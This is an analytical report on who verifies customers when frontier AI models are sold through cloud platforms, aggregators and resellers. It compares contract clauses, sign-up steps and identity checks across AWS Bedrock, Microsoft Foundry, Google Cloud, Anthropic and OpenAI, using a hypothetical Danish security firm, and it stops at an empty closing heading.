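# Who verifies the customer when cloud platforms and aggregators sell frontier AI models

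## How frontier models reach customers through other companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Business customers normally don't receive a copy of the model. Their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface) to a server that runs the model and returns the output. Each request carries a credential, often a secret string called an API key, which ties it to an account. The company that granted the account may have had good evidence about the customer or very little. The company that trained the model does the checking when it sells directly to the customer, but when the customer buys through another company, the checking may fall to that other company, to both, or to neither.

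Contracts and press reports use the names for these companies loosely, so this report defines them here. A *developer* is the company that trained a model and sets its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are developers. A *cloud platform* is a cloud company's service that offers several developers' models to the company's account holders. An *aggregator* offers many developers' models through one API and one bill, usually without running the models itself. A *reseller* is any company that sells model access to another company, with or without the developer's permission, so many aggregators are also resellers. The *end customer* is the person or organisation that uses the model at the end of the chain. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, trains the Gemini models and runs a cloud platform that offers Anthropic's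 Claude.

The cloud platforms' names change often. Amazon Bedrock belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft Foundry is the part of Microsoft's Azure cloud where customers choose and deploy models. Google renamed its equivalent, Vertex AI, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform at its Cloud Next conference, as Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) reported in May. This report calls it Google Cloud's Agent Platform. Its catalogue has more than 200 models, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play*.

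Companies buy frontier models through cloud platforms mostly because they already have accounts there. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock*, more than 100,000 organisations on Bedrock could take up OpenAI's models without a new vendor relationship, billing path or governance process, and their spending on the models counts toward what they have already committed to spend with AWS. One engineering manager quoted by InfoQ works under customer contracts that list the permitted data processors by name. Such a company has to renegotiate its contracts to add a new supplier, but may not have to when it uses a new model from an existing one.

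### The end of Azure exclusivity

Customers have only recently been able to choose which cloud platform supplies OpenAI's models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and was its exclusive cloud provider for years. The two companies dropped the exclusivity clause in January 2025, but Azure remained the only cloud platform with the right to offer OpenAI's API (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership*, 2026). That exclusive right ended on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could serve all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need.

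AWS followed within a day, on 28 April, with *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026). GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were ready for production use by 1 June, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). Amazon's (2026) dated log of the partnership lists the three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July and two cybersecurity models, for eligible customers only, on 11 August. AWS added OpenAI's flagship on 8 September, with *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

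Anthropic had earlier faced the question of who verifies the customer, because Claude was already sold through more than one cloud. From the spring of 2026, the question applied to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and to every organisation that had an AWS account but no previous dealings with OpenAI.

### Five different checks

A company can call a customer "verified" after doing any of five quite different things.

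The lightest customer check is to confirm a valid payment method. In a December 2025 version of its documentation, Microsoft required a paid Azure subscription for Claude in Foundry, with a billing account in a country where Anthropic sells the models. This shows that someone can pay from a permitted country but doesn't establish who they are, and a stolen card can pass.

The next step is a declared use, the customer's own statement of what it wants the model for. Anthropic collects one through the sign-up form for Claude Platform on AWS, along with the organisation's name, entity type and country, according to its documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS* as it stood in November 2026. Microsoft's starter kit for Claude in Foundry transmits similar "attestation values", including the organisation's name. Customers type these answers themselves and can easily give false ones, though a false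 answer may count against a customer later if its requests look nothing like the stated purpose.

Proof of identity is stronger and requires a person to produce evidence, such as a government document, that they are who they claim to be. Proof of an organisation's existence and ownership is separate and requires company registry records and the names of the people who own or control the firm. Neither implies the other, since a person with a genuine passport can claim to act for a company that does not exist, and a registered shell company can hide its owners.

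Unlike the other four, approval for an access tier is a decision about what a customer may have. An access tier is a level of capability, or of relaxed safeguards, open only to customers who have passed a stated check. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* listed Claude Fable 5 as open to all Bedrock customers and Claude Mythos 5 as "verification required". Such a label does not show which other checks the approval rests on. *Customer verification* is the general term for checking who a customer is and, for some models, what they intend to do and whether they qualify.

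### Six routes to a model

Which of these checks a company can carry out depends on its role in the sale. The seller is the company whose terms the customer accepts for the model, so it can require information as a condition of the contract. The operator runs the model and handles the requests. A third company may keep the customer's account, including the name, payment record and login history. In a direct sale the developer fills all three roles, while other routes split them between companies.

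| Route | Seller | Who runs the model | Who keeps the customer's account | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the developer (Claude API) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nov 2026 |
| Run by the cloud platform, sold by the developer (Claude in Bedrock) | Anthropic | AWS | AWS | June and Nov 2026 |
| The same route (GPT-5.6 Terra in Bedrock) | OpenAI | AWS | AWS | July and Aug 2026 |
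| Run and sold by the cloud platform (OpenAI models on Azure) | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | July 2026 |
| The same route (Llama and Mistral models in Bedrock) | AWS | AWS | AWS | June 2026 |
| Run by the developer, with cloud billing and login (Claude Platform on AWS) | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS and Anthropic | Nov 2026 |
| The same route (Claude in Microsoft Foundry) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft | June and Nov 2026 |
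| Through an aggregator's own key | Aggregator | Developer, or a cloud platform where the aggregator buys | Aggregator | By definition |
| Bring your own key (BYOK) | Developer | Developer | Developer, plus the aggregator for its own service | By definition |

The seller on Bedrock varies by model. In June 2026, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* listed Anthropic as the seller of Claude and AWS as the seller of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Mistral models. It also listed AWS as the seller of OpenAI's models, but the only ones it named were the gpt-oss family, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI is the listed seller of two of its closed models in the AWS Marketplace, where outside vendors sell to AWS customers (AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* and *OpenAI GPT-5.4 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*). A Bedrock customer can therefore use the same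 login to buy one OpenAI model from AWS and another from OpenAI.

Anthropic runs Claude in Microsoft Foundry, even though customers deploy it from Microsoft's portal, pay for it on their Azure bill and can choose an option called "Hosted on Azure". Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, as of November 2026, describes two hosting options, one on Azure's machines and one on Anthropic's own infrastructure, and calls the service "Anthropic-operated" under both. Microsoft's launch announcement also says that Anthropic operates the inference (running the trained model to produce outputs), processes the data and guarantees the service level. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported in June, based on Microsoft's documentation, that Anthropic is also the seller.

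OpenAI's and Anthropic's models look the same to a buyer on Azure, but InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Microsoft runs the OpenAI models as a first-party service, while Anthropic operates its own. Some buyers care about the difference. InfoQ quoted Gregor Beuster, an engineer, who expected Anthropic's role as operator to bother German companies and thought the OpenAI models were far easier to get approved.

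The last two routes differ in whose key is used for the request. An aggregator that uses its own key has an account with a developer or a cloud platform, and its customers have accounts only with the aggregator. The supplier therefore sees one large customer. Under BYOK, the end customer opens an account with the developer, creates a key there and gives it to the aggregator or application, which attaches it to that customer's requests. The end customer is then a direct customer of the developer, even though the requests pass through another company's software. Routes can also be combined, as when an aggregator buys from a cloud platform and a software company buys from the aggregator.

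### Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Bedrock

AWS customers can buy the same Claude model through two services, and comparing them shows how much depends on the operator. AWS (2026) offered Claude Fable 5 through both when the model came out on 9 June 2026.

With Claude in Bedrock, AWS runs the model on its own infrastructure. Anthropic describes the arrangement as "zero operator access", meaning that Anthropic staff cannot reach the servers. AWS authenticates the customer, sends the bill and is the data processor, and the customer needs no Anthropic account. Anthropic is still the seller, so its terms bind the customer. It also seems to have to approve requests for very high volumes, since a customer can ask for up to five million input tokens a minute (tokens are the word fragments developers use to meter text) without its further approval.

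Claude Platform on AWS reverses the arrangement. Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, while AWS supplies the login, the access permissions and the invoice. A customer first accepts a set of terms in the AWS console. AWS arranges the subscription and sends the customer to a page at Anthropic, where the customer gives an email address, fills in the form about the organisation and accepts Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. This creates a new Anthropic organisation tied to the AWS account. On each later request, AWS's gateway obtains a signed identity token for the caller and forwards it to Anthropic. Anthropic relies on AWS to identify the calling account, but it has its own record of the organisation behind the account and sets the rate limits.

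Anthropic operates the service wherever the model runs. It uses AWS infrastructure, but may also run the model elsewhere for workspaces that customers created before 18 September 2026.

Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations in regulated industries with certain compliance needs, and to those that want AWS as the sole data processor. These buyers partly want to keep Anthropic away from their data. This also gives Anthropic less information for identifying them, which makes AWS's own customer checks more important.

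### One firm, six routes

Pellworth Security is a hypothetical firm with 25 employees, registered in Denmark. Two founders own most of the shares and an investment fund owns the rest. Pellworth tests other companies' software for weaknesses, and it is building a web tool where clients upload their code and get a report written by an AI model. It wants access to Claude Fable 5 and would eventually also like Claude Mythos 5, which AWS describes as the same model without the safety classifiers and which only a small group of customers can use.

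If Pellworth buys directly from Anthropic, it opens an account with Anthropic, which is responsible for any check on the firm. If it buys through Bedrock, it can use the AWS account that one of its founders opened six years ago for web hosting. It accepts Anthropic's terms but doesn't open an Anthropic account, and the details the founder entered when opening the AWS account may be most of what anyone in the chain knows about the firm.

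Through Claude Platform on AWS, Pellworth logs in with the same existing account and also fills in Anthropic's form. If Pellworth already had a direct account, Anthropic would have two organisations for one firm, because it does not convert existing ones. Through Foundry, Pellworth needs an Azure subscription. Its requests run on Anthropic's own infrastructure because Fable 5 is not among the models that Anthropic hosts on Azure.

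No model in the table is available by every route. Anthropic sells Claude on both AWS and Azure, so Pellworth would have to switch models to buy one that a cloud platform both runs and sells, such as an OpenAI model on Azure. Microsoft would then sell the model, run it and manage Pellworth's account.

If an aggregator uses its own Anthropic key, Pellworth signs up with the aggregator, and Anthropic's records show the aggregator as the customer. If Pellworth instead enters its own key in the aggregator's settings, its requests reach Anthropic under Pellworth's account.

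Pellworth's clients are the end customers of the web tool, and none has an account on any of these routes. When a client uploads code, the request goes out under Pellworth's credentials or the aggregator's, and it doesn't include the client's name unless Pellworth adds it.

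## What the contracts make each company responsible for

A company that uses Claude in Bedrock accepts two contracts, one with AWS for the cloud account and one with Anthropic for the model. Under the AWS service terms updated on 11 May 2026, any customer who uses a third-party model agrees to that model's terms (AWS, 2026). ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, found the same clause in the version of 1 October 2026.

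AWS posts the developers' terms on the page that lists each model's seller. In June 2026 that page still had Anthropic's terms of 18 August 2025, which Anthropic can change with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes. Pellworth Security, the hypothetical Danish firm, accepts these terms by the time it first uses Claude. Because Pellworth is in the European Economic Area, its contract is with Anthropic Ireland, under Irish law.

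### What changes when the platform is the seller

Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock, so it has its own rights to ask the customer for information, suspend access and claim compensation. AWS applies its marketplace terms to the purchase. Writer and Twelve Labs, two smaller developers that sell their own models on Bedrock, specify in their agreements that AWS is not a party and has no obligations under them. Anthropic's terms don't say this explicitly, but they are an agreement between Anthropic and the customer only. If AWS has promised Anthropic to check customers, the promise is in a separate contract between the two companies.

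AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, and the customer's main agreement is with AWS. The extra terms for Qwen are links to licences on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish model weights. The customer must follow the licence, but AWS is the company that can demand information about the account or shut it down.

A developer can keep some rights even when the platform is the seller. AWS sells the Mistral models, but the customer promises to compensate Mistral for third-party claims caused by use that breaches Mistral's terms. AWS may also give Mistral the customer's account information, but only for business analytics and support.

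In Foundry, Microsoft gives xAI the right to enforce its acceptable use policy for the Grok models, and gives Meta the same right over its terms for Llama. This makes xAI and Meta third-party beneficiaries, meaning they can enforce a contract they did not sign. Microsoft sells these Llama models itself, so a developer can take action against a customer without being the seller, but it has to know who the customer is.

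### The right to ask who a customer is

Under clause D.2 of Anthropic's Bedrock terms, the customer "must cooperate with reasonable requests for information from Anthropic", including requests to verify the customer's identity and use of the service. Twelve Labs can investigate a suspected breach of its policy, and the customer must then help to remedy it, but Twelve Labs has no express right to ask for proof of identity.

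Under D.2, Anthropic may ask but has no duty to, and the clause sets no deadline and doesn't list acceptable documents. The stated purpose of a request is compliance with Anthropic's Usage Policy. A customer who refuses a reasonable request breaches D.2, which is one of Anthropic's grounds for suspending access.

AWS's own terms, which apply to all its services, require customers to ensure that their registration information is accurate, complete and not misleading. Customers must also provide information about their content when AWS reasonably requests it to verify compliance. Neither rule obliges AWS to check whether the registration details are true.

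Anthropic does not automatically receive the information AWS has about a customer. Clause 50.12.5 of the service terms allows AWS to share information about a customer's use of a model with the model's developer, but not the customer's content. The clause refers only to information about use, so it is unclear whether AWS may also share the customer's name. Mistral's terms, by contrast, list "Account Information" separately from usage information. Cohere, another developer on Bedrock, tells customers to expect the platform to send it usage data such as volume, which would not identify anyone on its own.

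AWS and Anthropic can share much more information on Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs the model. AWS may send Anthropic information about the customer's use and any data needed to provide the service, and Anthropic may send account and usage information back. This gives either company a contractual basis for telling the other if it notices something odd about an account.

### Resale and products built on a model

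Under D.4, a customer may not resell Anthropic's service unless Anthropic expressly approves. But under A.1, the customer may use Claude to power products for its own customers, whom the contract calls "Users". Pellworth's web tool looks like such a product, because its clients upload code and receive a report. If Pellworth instead gave clients a key and passed their requests directly to Claude, that would very likely count as resale.

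Many services fall between the two, and Anthropic's terms include no test for them. A chat application with its own branding and a few added instructions is arguably a product, though its users get nearly what they would get from the model itself. Cohere's terms are clearer: only the people who develop a customer's application may call the API directly, and end users may reach the models only through that application. Writer also bans resale but explicitly allows customers to build its models into their own applications.

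A permitted product can put as many unknown people behind one account as a forbidden resale can. D.5 makes Pellworth responsible for all activity under its account, and D.2 requires both Pellworth and its clients to follow Anthropic's policies. The commercial terms do not require Pellworth to find out who its clients are.

Pellworth also has only a narrow duty to report. D.5 requires it to tell Anthropic promptly if it believes someone has compromised the account, but a client who logs in normally and then misuses the tool has not compromised it. Cohere's customers have a wider duty, because they must notify Cohere immediately when a user breaks the agreement and follow its instructions, which may include cutting that user off.

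Similarly, the AWS customer agreement requires a customer that becomes aware that an end user has caused a breach to suspend that user's access immediately. Because the duty begins with awareness, a firm that keeps few records about its clients will seldom have to act on it. Examining clients closely means more work and more duties to suspend people, at least under this clause.

### Suspension

Anthropic may suspend a customer under clause I.3 if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's users, has broken the law, its policies or the resale rule. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but there is no notice period, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Pellworth could therefore lose access to Claude, and with it the whole web tool, over a single client's suspected breach.

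On Bedrock, however, AWS runs the model, and I.3 does not describe how Anthropic would cut a customer off there. Under a more explicit clause, Writer and Twelve Labs "may require that AWS suspend" the customer's access. Anthropic probably depends on AWS in the same way, through whatever agreement the two companies have.

AWS can also act on its own when it finds prohibited content. It normally notifies the customer and may suspend the service if the customer has not removed or disabled the content within two business days. It can remove or disable content without prior notice if the content is illegal or threatens the service. The two-day procedure is better suited to hosted content, such as a pirated film on a website, than to the use of an AI model, because a customer with a limit of five million input tokens a minute could send 14.4 billion tokens in 48 hours.

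AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for activity that violates AWS's policies or those of the model developers. The wording is again permissive (AWS "may use" these checks). Because the checks examine what a customer does with a model, they can catch misuse by a verified customer, but they would not reveal a false name given by someone who follows the policies.

### Who pays for misuse

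K.2 is an indemnity, a promise to cover another company's losses. Suppose one of Pellworth's clients uploads a hospital's code, finds a weakness and uses it to attack the hospital, which then sues Anthropic. Pellworth must defend Anthropic and pay what a court awards, because the claim relates to use that breaks Anthropic's Usage Policy. K.2 also covers claims related to anything Pellworth or its clients submit to the model, even if the submission breaks no rule.

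The contract limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but this limit does not apply to indemnities, so Pellworth could spend €20,000 a year on Claude and face a claim for millions. However, Pellworth does not have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement or violation of the law. If a statute required Anthropic to verify customers and it failed to, Pellworth might use this exception to avoid paying part of the claim.

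An indemnity protects Anthropic only to the extent that the company giving it can pay. A firm with 25 employees may go bankrupt before it pays a large award, and a shell company set up with false details may have no assets. Anthropic would then have to bear the cost itself or find the people behind the shell, which would take information that few of these contracts require anyone to collect. The indemnity does little to deter someone who never intended to pay, though it gives honest customers a reason to be careful.

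The customer's indemnity in section K.2 of Anthropic's terms protects Anthropic and does not mention AWS. By contrast, the Bedrock terms of Luma, a developer of video models, let AWS enforce the customer's indemnity as a third-party beneficiary. With Claude, AWS has to rely on its own agreement with the customer.

The table compares four developers' models on Bedrock, based on the developers' terms in AWS's June 2026 list and AWS's May 2026 service terms.

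| Question | Claude | Twelve Labs models | Mistral models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the seller? | Anthropic | Twelve Labs | AWS | AWS |
| Whose usage rules bind the customer? | Anthropic's and AWS's | Twelve Labs' and AWS's | AWS's, plus Mistral's conditions | AWS's, plus the model licence |
| Who may demand information about the customer? | Anthropic (identity and use); AWS (accurate registration details, content) | AWS; Twelve Labs may investigate breaches | AWS, which may share account information with Mistral | AWS |
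| Who may suspend? | Anthropic and AWS | AWS, including at Twelve Labs' demand | AWS | AWS |
| May the customer resell access? | Only with Anthropic's approval | No | No specific clause in Mistral's conditions | Depends on AWS's terms and the licence |
| Who pays if a third party sues the developer over misuse? | Customer | Customer | Customer | Depends on the licence |

### OpenAI's models

The contract for an OpenAI model on Bedrock also depends on the seller. AWS sells the gpt-oss models, and customers who use them accept OpenAI's published licence and usage policy. Under AWS's marketplace listing for GPT-5.6 Terra, buyers must accept OpenAI's own licence agreement when they subscribe. AWS's documentation page for the model, *GPT-5.6 Terra*, refers customers to the general list of third-party terms.

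OpenAI's general services agreement of May 2025, which covers direct customers, requires them to give accurate and current account information and forbids them to resell or lease access to their accounts (OpenAI, 2025). This suggests what OpenAI normally requires, although its Bedrock agreement may differ. Much like AWS's rule on registration details, these terms place duties on the customer. They give OpenAI a reason to close an account if it discovers that someone opened it under a false name.

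In its business terms, OpenAI also forbids customers from letting end users break its policies and from making their account credentials available to third parties. Read literally, the credentials rule would cover a customer who gives an OpenAI key to an aggregator under a bring-your-own-key arrangement.

OpenAI's ordinary models on Bedrock raise the same practical question as Claude. OpenAI can write any identity requirement into its licence, but AWS holds the customer's account, so OpenAI depends on AWS or the customer for facts about who the customer is. The restricted cybersecurity models come with additional conditions.

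### Claude through Microsoft

Customers who buy Claude in Foundry agree to Anthropic's terms of use, according to Microsoft's documentation. Anthropic also operates the service, so it both contracts with the customer and receives the customer's requests, though Microsoft keeps the Azure account.

In Microsoft's own online services, administrators could once choose to use Anthropic's models under Anthropic's separate commercial terms. Microsoft is withdrawing that option and has made Anthropic a subprocessor under Microsoft's terms, meaning that Anthropic handles data on Microsoft's behalf. An organisation that uses Claude this way no longer accepts Anthropic's commercial terms, and Anthropic would normally have to ask Microsoft who the organisation is.

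A company may have agreed to identify itself to Anthropic when it uses Claude in one Microsoft product but not when it uses Claude in another. The second arrangement is probably simpler for the customer, which has fewer contracts to review and a single company to hold responsible. But it also leaves Anthropic without a direct contract with the customer, so identifying the customer depends more on Microsoft's checks.

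### Would anyone notice an excluded owner?

Anthropic restricts access by location and ownership. Its Bedrock terms incorporate a Supported Regions Policy, which covers where customers may use its services. A company in a permitted country can still be ineligible because of who owns it. Clause M.8 also forbids customers from giving access to people, organisations or countries under US sanctions.

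A country restriction is fairly easy to check roughly from a billing address or the origin of a request, but an ownership restriction is harder. Suppose a company in an excluded country controls the investment fund that owns part of Pellworth, and the fund buys out both founders. Pellworth is still a Danish company with the same name, staff, address and payment card, so its AWS account looks the same as before.

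AWS's rule on accurate information might not expose the change, because it applies to the information a customer provides, and Pellworth's registration details may all still be true. AWS would learn about the new owner if it asked, but its service terms don't require it to ask about ownership, at registration or later.

AWS consents in advance to customers assigning their accounts to other companies if the assignment meets its requirements. Anthropic's clause M.4 requires a customer to get Anthropic's written consent before assigning the contract. If Pellworth sold its Claude business and AWS account to another company, the buyer would need Anthropic's agreement. But when a fund buys Pellworth's shares, Pellworth remains the customer and ordinarily assigns nothing, so Anthropic doesn't learn of the sale through M.4.

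Anthropic could use D.2 to ask Pellworth who its owners are. Pellworth might object that the clause covers information to support compliance with the Usage Policy, whereas the ownership restriction is part of Anthropic's rules on supported regions. Anthropic could reply that a company's identity includes its owners. Anthropic also has the stronger practical position, because under I.3 it can suspend Pellworth as soon as it reasonably believes Pellworth has broken the regional policy, without relying on D.2.

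But Anthropic would first need a reason to look at Pellworth. With Claude in Bedrock, Anthropic has no account record, and the information AWS may share concerns Pellworth's use of the model, so it would not show a change of shareholders. Claude Platform on AWS is somewhat better, because Anthropic's sign-up form gives it a name and country to compare with a company register. But the register might show only the Danish fund and not the company behind it.

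Pellworth is therefore the company most likely to know that its owner has changed. It must comply with the regional policy, but the commercial terms don't expressly require it to report the change. An honest firm might read the policy and stop using Claude, but a dishonest one could keep using it until a journalist, a former employee or a government told Anthropic.

The contracts are good evidence of what Anthropic and AWS are allowed to do in this case, but poor evidence of what either company does. D.2 would read the same whether Anthropic checked the owners of every Bedrock customer each year or had never checked one. To tell the difference, an outsider would need figures such as how many customers Anthropic had asked for proof of ownership, how many it had suspended as a result, and how often AWS had supplied the name behind an account. None of the terms requires either company to keep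 or publish such figures.

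## What cloud platforms check before a customer can use a model

The platforms' setup instructions are better evidence of what the platforms do than their contracts are, because a customer who skips a required step usually gets an error message. The instructions may leave out undisclosed checks, such as screening new accounts against a sanctions list. But they show what a customer has to provide before using a model, which is usually very little for models open to ordinary customers.

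### Amazon Bedrock, step by step

According to AWS's *Request access to models*, as of July 2026, a customer needs up to three things besides an AWS account: a valid payment method for AWS Marketplace, marketplace permissions and, for Claude only, a completed form about the intended use.

Pellworth sets these permissions itself, so AWS learns nothing about the company from them. A Pellworth administrator decides which employees may subscribe to marketplace products, and once one of those employees has enabled a model, everyone in the account can use it. AWS also says that it doesn't sell OpenAI's models through the Marketplace, so these permissions don't control access to them. That statement probably refers to the gpt-oss models, because GPT-5.6 Terra has a marketplace listing.

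Customers do not have to apply for access. When an account first sends a request to another developer's model, Bedrock starts the subscription in the background, which takes up to 15 minutes. Requests may succeed during that time, but later ones fail if the account does not meet a requirement. An account without a valid payment method might therefore get a few answers before AWS blocks it. A programmer can also commit the company to the model developer's terms by running a line of code. AWS advises companies that want to read the terms first to block the model until they have done so.

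### Models switched on by default

Until October 2025, Amazon Bedrock customers had to activate each model by hand. AWS then switched on all serverless models (those a customer can use without setting up servers) in its commercial regions (*Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models*, 2025), but it kept the form that customers must submit to use Anthropic's models.

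AWS also retired the console page where customers had activated models, as it explained in *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*. A company that doesn't want its staff to use a model now has to write a rule blocking it. Deleting access to the model isn't enough, because the next request restores it.

The old activation step required someone at the company to decide that the account should have the model, though it probably did little to verify who the customer was. Now an account that Pellworth's founder opened for web hosting can call many frontier models without anyone at Pellworth or AWS considering whether it should.

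### Anthropic's first-time-use form

AWS collects six pieces of information on Anthropic's behalf: the company's name, its website, its industry, an alternative industry entry if none on the list fits, a description of the intended use, and whether the users will be internal, external or both. A person without a company website can give a portfolio, a GitHub profile or a project's web address. The description can be up to 8,192 characters long, and a customer's software can submit the form without anyone opening the console.

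Anthropic confirmed in November 2026, in the setup guide for its coding tool Claude Code, that customers get access as soon as they submit the form, so no person reads it before the customer can make a first request. AWS could still run an automatic check at that moment, and AWS or Anthropic could read the forms later, but neither company describes doing so.

AWS stores the answers, and a customer can retrieve them through a function that AWS documents in *GetUseCaseForModelAccess*. The function returns only the answers, with no field for whether anyone has reviewed them. AWS refers to the form's "approval", but access is immediate, so approval seems to be automatic. AWS GovCloud, a separate set of regions for US government work, may be an exception, because AWS tells customers there that it grants or denies access depending on their answers.

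The form can still be useful later if a reviewer compares the account's requests with the stated purpose. A truthful declaration could also protect Pellworth, because honest security testing can look a lot like preparation for an attack. But the reviewer needs both the form and the requests to make the comparison. On Bedrock, AWS has both, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic sees even the form.

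One submission can also cover a whole AWS organisation, which is a group of accounts under a single management account. If a company with 300 accounts submits the form from its management account, the other 299 inherit the submission. A description written for a customer-service chatbot would then cover a research team that started using Claude two years later. Customers have to submit the form again only for AWS regions that are off by default.

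### The endpoint without a form

AWS doesn't require Anthropic's form from customers who use Claude through bedrock-mantle, one of Bedrock's two endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests). It gives no reason for the exemption.

Bedrock-mantle is a main route into Amazon Bedrock. AWS rebuilt the Bedrock console around this endpoint in June 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock launches a redesigned console optimized for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026). In November 2026 the endpoint offered Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, among others, but Anthropic noted that Bedrock served the newer Fable 5.2 only through its other endpoint, bedrock-runtime. Different versions of AWS's *Inference using Anthropic Messages API* recommend different endpoints for new applications, so it is hard to say which one most new customers use.

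Some bedrock-mantle customers probably fill in the form anyway. Anthropic tells companies that connect its desktop app to bedrock-mantle to enable Claude models in their AWS account first, which usually involves the form. But if the exemption works as AWS describes, customers who would rather not declare a use can avoid the form by choosing bedrock-mantle, so the stored forms are an incomplete list of who uses Claude on Bedrock.

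### Microsoft Foundry

In June 2026, Microsoft had the strictest entry conditions for Claude. Only customers with an Enterprise Agreement or the enterprise version of Microsoft's standard customer agreement could use Claude in Foundry. Microsoft allowed them 2,000 requests a minute for each Opus model and set everyone else's default limit at zero. It also excluded free trials, student accounts and subscriptions that ran only on Azure credits.

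Microsoft limited which billing countries were eligible and did not accept enterprise accounts located in South Korea. It also excluded Cloud Solution Provider subscriptions, which customers buy from a Microsoft partner instead of Microsoft. Excluding them leaves one fewer company between Anthropic and the end customer.

These conditions limit who can become a customer, but the form is short. According to Anthropic's November 2026 guide, a customer deploying for the first time reviews the marketplace terms, selects an industry and clicks to agree. The guide lists "an active Azure subscription" as a requirement and doesn't mention an enterprise agreement. Microsoft may have dropped the enterprise requirement after Claude became generally available in Foundry, or Anthropic may have left it out of the guide.

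Microsoft has run its own check for some OpenAI models. It required customers to register for GPT-5, but not for the mini, nano and chat versions (Microsoft, 2025). Applicants had to give their company's name, address and planned use, and confirm that they were applying for their own organisation and not for a customer. Registering didn't automatically give access, so Microsoft could presumably turn an applicant down, unlike AWS, whose form gives access instantly. Customers already approved for GPT-5 didn't have to reapply for GPT-5-codex, according to Microsoft's release notes. These rules date from 2025, and Microsoft may treat newer models differently.

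### Google Cloud

Google Cloud requires the least from customers. In November 2026, the steps in its *Request predictions with Claude models* were to sign in, create a project, turn on billing and the platform's API, and click "Enable" on the model's page, with no questionnaire. An employee also needs a Google Cloud role that allows them to enable other developers' models, but the customer decides who gets that role, as on AWS.

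Google Cloud seems to have asked for more in the past. An undated answer in the thread *Can't Enable any Anthropic Models* on its developer forum describes a request form for Claude that was "subject to approval by Anthropic". The form asked for a Google account and a project identifier. If Anthropic did review these requests, it has since stopped deciding whether to approve each customer.

Google Cloud enforces one condition about the sales chain. A customer can't accept the terms or enable Claude if its billing account is managed by a reseller that Anthropic bars from reselling its products. Google Cloud learns something about who sold the account from this check, but nothing about the company using it.

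In the Google-managed service, Google runs Claude and handles the billing and data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Anthropic manages a second service, described in *Claude on Google Cloud*, that uses Google's login and billing.

### What the developers ask for directly

Both OpenAI and Anthropic can ask direct customers for much stronger evidence. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* described two separate checks. In one, business verification, a company gives its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address, and its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may also ask for a registration or tax number, official documents, and evidence that the person applying is authorised to do so. It may compare the answers with government records and screen the company for risk, and it can decline the application.

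To verify their identity, a person photographs an original government ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for someone to open a series of accounts under the same passport.

As of August 2026, Anthropic's checks are similar, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. Individuals show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation does the same and also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images, which Anthropic can access when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

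But not all direct customers go through these checks. OpenAI "may ask" for verification before a customer uses certain models or features, and a customer that fails keeps its existing access. Anthropic was introducing its checks for "a few use cases", which it didn't list. TechRadar's April 2026 report that Claude users would soon need to provide government ID to use the service overstated the requirement. Neither developer lists the names of a company's owners among the information it requests, so the checks could confirm that Pellworth exists without revealing who controls the fund behind it.

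In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the research firm Forrester expected Anthropic's identity checks to deter some misuse and make it easier to connect a user's activity. It also thought some users might move to developers that don't check IDs, or run their own models. If Anthropic asks for ID only on its direct service, those users might be able to keep using Claude by buying it through a cloud account.

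### Does the requirement follow the model to another platform?

Customers apparently don't need a verified organisation at OpenAI to use its models on Bedrock. The prerequisites AWS listed in July 2026 don't include one, and the only form among them is Anthropic's. AWS's sample code calls GPT-5.5 with a Bedrock key, so customers don't need an OpenAI account that OpenAI could verify. When AWS added GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told customers they could call the model directly through Bedrock's APIs.

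On Azure, Microsoft's registration replaced OpenAI's check for GPT-5. Microsoft asked customers about their company and its plans, but doesn't describe asking for a government ID.

OpenAI also warns that its approval of a customer for one "access path" does not necessarily activate another. Anthropic promises not to share identity data except with its fraud prevention partners or when the law requires it, so it couldn't simply send AWS the evidence it has about a customer.

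OpenAI's verification article doesn't name the models that require a verified organisation, so an outsider can't compare its requirements with those on Bedrock and Azure model by model. AWS or OpenAI could also check certain customers without documenting it. But the published steps for using Bedrock never require a customer to prove its identity to OpenAI.

### What each company knows about Pellworth

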